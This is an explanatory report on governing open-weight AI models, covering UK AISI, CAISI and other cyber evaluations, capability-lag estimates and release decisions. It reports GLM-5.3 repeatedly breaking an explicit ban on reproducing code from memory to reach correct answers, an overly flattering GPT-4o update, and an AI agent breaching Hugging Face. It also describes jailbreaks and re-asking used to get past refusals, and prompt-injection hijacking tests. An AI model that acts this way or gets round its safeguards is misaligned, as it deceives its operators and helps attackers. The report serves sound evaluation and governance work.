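# Safety governance of the most capable open-weight AI models and the safety capability gap among downstream developers

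## Open-weight models, the people who build on them, and what safety capability means

An AI language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send in requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, and businesses build products on them. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company that trained the model can no longer see what they do with it, block a user or push out a fix. Much of the work of keeping the model safe then falls to whoever adapts and runs it, and they may not be able to do it.

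A hypothetical company of thirty people sells booking and billing software to dental practices. In December 2026 it downloads Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon has just released, and fine-tunes it (trains it further, changing its weights) on eight years of its own support conversations. The company then offers the fine-tuned model through a chat window where dental staff and patients can ask questions and move appointments.

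The company is invented, but its plan is ordinary. When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo on 1 December, it pitched the model to customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Amazon's download page on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository for such models, gives one command to install the serving software and a second to start the server. But finding suitable hardware is harder. According to LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a French trade-press report, a model of this size will remain difficult to run on a company's own premises. The dental software company will therefore probably rent machines or pay another firm to run the model, and that choice affects who can monitor the assistant later.

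### From Llama 2 to Ergo

In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. Meta released Llama 2 for general use on 18 July that year. In *AI Openness* (2026), OpenUK, a British body for open technology that partnered with Meta on the launch, counts the release among the most influential steps in the field's history.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by over 100 experts. R1 moved share prices, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one did anything economically valuable with it. Though that is probably an exaggeration, the paper draws a useful contrast with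 two models from the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that these can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (jobs in which a model takes a string of actions by itself) that made Anthropic's revenue rise sharply.

More open-weight models have followed. Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 and then V4.1 Flash, which Brand and Lambert (2026) put first in their October survey, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. Mistral, in France, has Large 4, and Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American start-up, has the Inkling models. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 but offers the Qwen 3.7 generation only through its own paid interface, so a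 developer that has released open models before may not release its next one openly.

### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers tend to call all of this "open source". People's Daily Online acknowledges that, for AI models, the phrase mostly means open weights. In ordinary software, it means that anyone may read, change and share the code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published a version for AI in October 2024 that requires the training code, the parameters and enough information about the training data for someone else to recreate the system. Very few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the definition requires.

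Licences for open-weight models also fall short of open source. Llama 2's licence included two terms that an open-source licence could not. It required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately with Meta, and it prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models.

The dental software company can run and change Ergo, but it cannot look up the data Ergo was trained on, so if the assistant gives strange advice about sedation, nobody at the company can trace that advice to a training document.

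Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access between a fully secret model and a fully open one: a chat application, then an API (an interface through which other software can send requests), then an API that also permits fine-tuning, then downloadable weights, then weights together with data and code. Some closed models can therefore be fine-tuned too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that when someone uses a closed provider's fine-tuning service to strip out safety training, the provider can detect it and revoke access. With open weights, the user holds a copy of the model, so the provider can do neither. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to weights as the most important component for governance, ahead of licence terms, which developers struggle to enforce.

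### Who stands between the weights and the customer

A closed provider trains the model, runs it and often owns the application. With open weights, different organisations in different countries can perform these roles. The most usable breakdown of the roles is Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came from a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024.

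The upstream developer, Amazon in the example, trains the original model and releases its weights. An adapter produces a derivative model by fine-tuning the released model, merging it with another or compressing it. An application builder puts a model into a product. The term downstream developer covers both adapters and application builders, and the dental software company is both. A hosting provider runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. The users, here receptionists and patients, may not know which model is answering them.

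Some hosts run models for their users, while repositories such as Hugging Face mainly distribute the files. Partnership on AI groups both under "hosting services" but notes that their positions differ. A company that runs a model sees the requests sent to it, but a site that only distributes the weights sees the download and not how the model is used afterward.

An organisation can fill more than one of these roles. Amazon also hosts Ergo. Customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download the weights from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Hosting is also a large business. Cloutier and colleagues put traffic at one provider, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day in August 2026.

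Safeguards can be part of the model or the system around it. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Downstream developers get them with the download, although fine-tuning can weaken them even when the new data are harmless. System-level safeguards include input and output filters, logs that someone reviews, and rules that lock abusive accounts. The filter is often a guard model, a separate and usually small model that screens the main model's requests and answers. The weights file includes none of these system-level safeguards. Some upstream developers publish a guard model alongside the main one, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but the downstream developer still has to install it.

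Anyone who holds the weights can switch such filters off, as writers on misuse stress, and this matters when the user is a criminal. The dental software company doesn't want to disable filters and is more likely to fail by never turning any on. Partnership on AI calls the first case misuse and the second reckless use, meaning harm that comes from misguided or uninformed choices, and asks policymakers not to concentrate on misuse alone.

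### The safety jobs, and who does them after release

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that because every request to a closed model passes through the provider's own interface, the provider can check who its customers are, filter content, watch for misuse, enforce its usage policy, and patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be hazardous. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is a sixth job. The table combines the paper's account with Partnership on AI's lists of who could take on each measure.

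| Job | Closed provider | Dental software company | Hosting provider | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Tests the model it serves | Can test its own version | Can test the models it offers | Routine testing of derivatives before use |
| Filtering | Screens all traffic | Has to add filters suited to its product | Can screen traffic on its machines | Filtering on copies whose operators install none |
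| Monitoring | Sees all traffic | Sees its own users | Sees hosted traffic | Any view across downloaded copies |
| Account bans | Can shut out any user | Can shut out its own users | Can shut out a client | Cutting off someone who has the weights |
| Incident response | Takes reports, investigates, withdraws the model | Takes reports, can turn off its assistant | Can stop serving the model | Recall of existing copies |
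| Patching | Replaces the model for everyone | Has to fetch the new version and redo its own work | Can update the versions it serves | Any assurance that a fix reaches every derivative |

Testing is the weakest part of the arrangement. Amazon can test Ergo thoroughly, but the dental practices will use a version further trained on eight years of support conversations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that an evaluation applies only to the particular model tested. A released model that passed may have derivatives that would fail, and no mechanism exists to test them before people use them. A conscientious company can test its own derivative, but no one in the chain checks that it did.

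Monitoring depends on that early choice about hardware. If the company pays a hosting provider, the provider can also notice when someone tries to use the booking assistant for fraud. If the company rents bare machines and runs the model itself, no one else is watching. A host can ban a customer, but the ban has limited effect because the customer can move to another host or download the weights. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, Fireworks, Together AI, Modal, Baseten and DigitalOcean announced support in quick succession, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026).

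Suppose Amazon finds a flaw in Ergo and publishes corrected weights. The dental software company's version keeps the flaw until someone there hears about the fix, downloads the new file, repeats the fine-tuning and tests the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, that such updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. When many products are built on a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

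Closed providers do not handle all of the safety work either. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these providers have only a narrow view of what their customers do with a model, and that fine-tuning services can override the guardrails of hosted models too. A company that built its booking assistant on a closed model would still have to check that it does not double-book appointments or disclose one patient's details to another. With open weights, the downstream developer has more of this work to do and loses the provider that would have caught some of what it missed. Laws in some places assign parts of this work, but developers with a legal duty may still lack the skill to carry it out.

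### Safety capability and the three gaps

Safety capability is an organisation's ability to evaluate, safeguard, monitor and repair the AI system it runs. For the dental software company, that means having someone who can write test questions and interpret the results, someone who reads the conversations that the filter flags, and a way to restore last month's version that the person on duty on Saturday knows how to use.

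How much of this ability an organisation needs depends on the deployment. It needs little for an assistant that only recites opening hours. It needs much more if the assistant can also access patient records and change bookings, even though the staff and the model are the same. The safety capability gap is how far an operator's ability falls short of what its deployment needs.

Discussions of open-weight models involve two other gaps, and the three are easy to confuse.

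Capability lag is the time, in days or months, between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind its closed equivalent. The lag compares how quickly developers reach the same performance and doesn't measure anyone's safeguards.

The safeguard-removal gap is the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. If a model gives real help on 5 of 100 test questions about breaking into computer networks, and on 60 after someone removes its refusals, the gap is 55 percentage points. Tse and colleagues call this the "safety gap" and want developers to estimate it before training starts, because the evidence they cite shows it widening as models grow. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance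 of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for the safety information that existing rules do not get developers to disclose, such as which earlier models shaped a new one.

A small safeguard-removal gap does not necessarily mean that a model is safe. A dangerous model released without safeguards has a gap of zero, because there is nothing to remove. An organisation with good filters and alert staff may also run a model with a large safeguard-removal gap and have no safety capability gap. The quantities still affect one another. As capability lag shrinks, small companies get stronger models sooner and give them harder tasks, which raises the safety capability they need. Unless their abilities grow at the same pace, their safety capability gap widens.

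### Why release is final, and how to count what it adds

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published the same year and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model in the same way, because it could stop distributing the file but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

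Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the large repositories a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards. It therefore has to decide whether to release them without knowing what techniques people will later invent to modify them. One consequence is staged release, in which a developer opens access in steps, for instance to vetted testers, then through a paid interface, and only then as weights, so that it can reverse every step but the last.

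Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. By that standard Ergo may have added rather little, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks and scores higher on the general index that Raschka uses. This is only a presumption, because a general index is a poor guide to any specific danger. The concept of marginal risk has made the debate more rigorous, since people used to count every harmful thing a model could do as a harm of releasing it.

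Marginal risk also has a weakness that Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both acknowledge. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases in a row can each look acceptable next to the one before and still add up to a large increase in risk that no one decided to accept. Marginal risk is also meant to help the upstream developer decide whether to release a model. It has little bearing on the dental software company, whose assistant can leak patient records however many similar models already exist.

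### What open weights offer in return

The case for open weights starts with their benefits to developers like the dental software company, which can keep patient conversations on machines it controls, without a third party reading them. It can also adapt the model to its field. Bengio and colleagues mention similar adaptations for legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages, some of which large developers have little commercial reason to attempt. The company avoids the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model, and it may pay less to use an open model than a closed one. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

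Downloaded weights cannot be recalled, for safety or any other reason, and this permanence is valuable to customers. According to OpenUK, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide at short notice in June 2026, and the government did not lift most of the restrictions until the end of the month. A business using downloaded weights would have carried on.

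Open weights also help researchers. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and R1 gave independent safety researchers a model close to the frontier to study. More outsiders can look for flaws and compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes discovering flaws more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The benefit grows when developers also share data, code and documentation, which by Mozilla's count they seldom do in full. Open release can also spread power more widely. If only a few companies in two or three countries can run, inspect and alter the strongest models, everyone else accepts their terms. Tse and colleagues list spreading that ability among the chief benefits of openness. One of the two organisations behind their framework is in the business of releasing open-weight models, but critics of open release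 make the same point.

Defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse their requests. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, safety rules prevented some closed tools from helping with the forensic work. The team instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, reviewed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the breach. 字母榜 takes this account from an alliance of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, that campaigns for open models and so had reason to choose this example. The response also required engineers who could deploy a very large model during an emergency, which the dental software company does not have.

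## Government and independent tests of open-weight models

GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face's engineers ran during their breach, was among the open-weight models that outsiders tested most closely in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did most of the official testing. Their published tests of these models mostly concern hacking, which suits automatic testing because software can check whether an attack worked.

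Downstream developers can learn from the results roughly how soon a downloadable model will match today's best closed one and how much protection comes with the weights.

### The British lag study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI chose these two because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

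The first part used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen require a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years in the field (apprentice level), 19 require three to ten years (practitioner), and 8 require more than ten years (expert). Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

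GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and a much larger token budget, the same closed models were the nearest matches.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. In the range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps in order, across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for this. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven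 months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 comes from these two parts. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier tests were internal and similar but not identical in design, so the narrowing is less certain than the July figure.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro doesn't get as far in each.

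### How scores become months

AISI converts scores to months by finding the closed model that scored about the same as the open one and counting the time between their release dates. This method is simple, but it can only measure the gap to a date when a closed developer released a model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the three months between those releases account for the whole difference between AISI's 4-month and 7-month figures.

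CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical model called item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Every AI model has an unknown ability θ, and every task has an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large grid of results. It then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI fitted 35 models on 15 benchmarks for overall capability and fitted hacking separately. The lag is how much earlier the closed frontier reached the open model's ability.

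This approach can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests, but it assumes that a single number captures a model's ability. A model that is good at short puzzles and poor at long attacks will get a middling θ, and a lag calculated from that θ will not show the difference that AISI found.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the statistics. On one set of school competition problems in mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, leaving almost no gap from which to estimate a lag in months. CAISI wrote a private software test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Z.ai had claimed, based on standard coding benchmarks,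 that GLM-5.2 stood between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so lags estimated from those tests are probably too short.

The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag on its general capability index at four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a hacking version of the same index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

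The number of days also depends on the end date chosen. Raschka gives 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, counting to the day Moonshot published the weights. Raschka's chart shows 93 days for the same model, which fits a count to 3 December, the date of the post. By the chart's count, Ergo, the model the dental software company chose, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Closed model it matched | Lag |
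|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
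| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | Closed frontier | 4 months on average |

AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. They used largely different tasks, which is some reassurance that the result is reliable. Estimates conflict on whether open models trail the frontier by more in hacking than in overall capability. CAISI's numbers put the lag in hacking two months shorter than the overall lag, and Epoch's put it two or three months longer, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

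A lag in months also does not measure how much weaker the open model is. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that uses the flaw to make the program misbehave). CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview, announced two months earlier, at 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on hacking, but the gap in scores was large because the best closed models had improved sharply in April.

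### Why long attacks give a longer lag

Small differences in reliability have a large effect over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 97% of steps would complete the whole attack about 38% of the time. A model that succeeds at 90% would complete it about 3% of the time, even though the two would perform similarly on single tasks. Real agents can retry failed steps, which reduces the less reliable model's disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

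The steps also come in a fixed order, so one obstacle can end a run. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from this whether the model lacked a specific hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because better software around the model might fix a planning problem without new training.

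Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines through bounded technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research on real software. The model did best on the bounded tasks.

AISI nevertheless treats its range result as weaker evidence than its result on narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges. The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run network, because they have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

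### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests, so their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

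Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

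On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The single success matters more than the average because an attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate were 10%, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two strongest closed models the institutes had tested completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts, so Kimi K3 was clearly less reliable.

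The Decoder suggests that training on another model's answers may explain why Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so few of the copied answers would be about hacking. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had simply put less work into hacking skills. If Moonshot did use filtered answers, tests of its next model showed that they held it back only briefly.

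### The autumn tests

AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, soon did. On 17 September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that rating and add their own analysis in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview in one crucial respect, its ability to build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier.

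Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump in capability, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On 2 October the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That finding was based on a comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude models, and the institute decided to repeat the test with GLM-5.3.

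GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute's staff then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it had written in those tasks earned no points. They changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and results to the model. Two concerned whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, above the 5.22 that Opus 4.8 had scored, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37.

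GLM-5.3 gained full control over what the program executed next in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The grading tool confirmed that the attacks worked by running the submitted code. Z.ai reported a score of about 8.70 for its own model, and CAISI about 9.8, although CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese institute allowed only one.

These results are strong evidence that evaluators can badly underestimate an open-weight model. Testers use a closed model through an interface its developer has already configured, but they have to set up the software for an open-weight model themselves, and a setup error can look like a lack of ability. AISI admits that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did no special tuning for them. CAISI reduced this risk in its assessment of GLM-5.2 by following Z.ai's recommended settings,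 keeping the model's internal reasoning, and reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores before relying on its own.

A developer with less safety capability might not have caught the error. The repeat test of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours of running time, so a company of thirty people could run it. But a national institute needed specialists to read the logs before it got a meaningful number. A small developer that got 0.61 on the same benchmark might have concluded that the model was harmless.

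The Japanese institute cautions that its tests ran V8 alone, without the protections that surround it in a real browser, and that all 41 flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses or finished exploits during training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular found direct evidence of this kind of memory in a separate test. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as confirmation of what the model had already found. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memory therefore makes both open and closed models look better at discovering flaws than they are, but it does not necessarily distort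 the measured lag between them.

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios that draw on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. The first closed model with which Irregular had seen this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That implies a lag of around eight months, which is longer than any estimate in the table and again comes from tests of long attacks.

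In December 2026, the British institute AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which used three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot opened to users in October and released as weights in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 from June, a lag of four or five months depending on which date is used. AISI judges that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, while openly available models have become more capable. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, and Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier as of June rather than December.

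### What the models refused

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses hacking requests in two ways. In the first test, it sent 30 single requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the answers it did give often contained less useful detail than without the jailbreak. In the second test, CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks and let it work as an agent for up to 300 turns, and the model never refused.

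The requests differed mainly in whether they stated a malicious purpose. CAISI wrote one into each of the 30 requests because much security work is dual-use, done by both attackers and defenders. An ExploitBench task states no such purpose and could come from a researcher checking a patch. GLM-5.2 seems to have responded more to stated intent than to the activity itself, and an attacker can easily leave the intent out.

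The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a starker result from the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. Claude's refusals indicate that the tasks were recognisably risky, so neutral wording cannot fully explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

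Test results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, to match what a self-hosting user would have. It tested the refusals of Opus and GPT-5.5 with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own interface, where Z.ai can add filters, might give different results. The Next Web's account does not specify how SaferAI accessed the model, so it is unclear whether access explains part of the difference between SaferAI's result and CAISI's.

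Hosted models do not always have effective filters. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were published, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against "safeguarded" Claude models. The word "safeguarded" suggests that those Claude models had Anthropic's filters around them. If so, the comparison shows what an attacker would face in practice, but not whose refusal training is better. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many different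 requests in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

These refusals make the lag figures harder to interpret. CAISI measured the capabilities of the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, and so did the joint assessment of Kimi K3. That is the right way to estimate when open models will reach a given level. But the public cannot use the unfiltered versions, and most organisations never had access to Mythos Preview. An open model that carries out a criminal's requests may already be more useful to them than a stronger closed model that may block those requests, even if the open model's measured capabilities are months behind.

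CAISI left the refusal training in place in every model it tested. It describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong protocol would count as much as a working one. SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks.

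CAISI's tests of agent hijacking are more relevant than any of the above to the dental software company, whose assistant reads messages from strangers. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a simulated workspace with emails, calendar events and documents, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that continually generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

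Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 points to another risk for such a company. The researchers explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. An operator that checked only the answers would have missed the violations. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

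## How developers decided what to release

Outsiders ran most of the tests in the previous section after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to release them. A developer has to make that decision using its own tests and those of any outsiders it gives early access. Five releases in mid-2026 show how differently developers made it.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for the model. Many large developers have one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), describes such frameworks as sets of if-then commitments.

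In a safety framework, a developer names in advance the safeguards it will apply if tests show that a model has passed a set level of dangerous capability. These can include withholding the model from the public. Without such a document, outsiders could not tell which test result, if any, would have changed Z.ai's plans for GLM-5.2.

Security companies supplied some of the missing evidence within about a week. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry and Semgrep had each found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models, on tests of investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI also assessed the model after its release.

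Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. The joint British and American assessment came out between those dates, so a week is enough for a preliminary government test.

Moonshot does not seem to have presented the wait as a safety measure. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, who in August, after Kimi K3, knew of no Chinese lab before Z.ai that had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule, despite the institutes' finding that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks.

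### Inkling and the comparison with existing models

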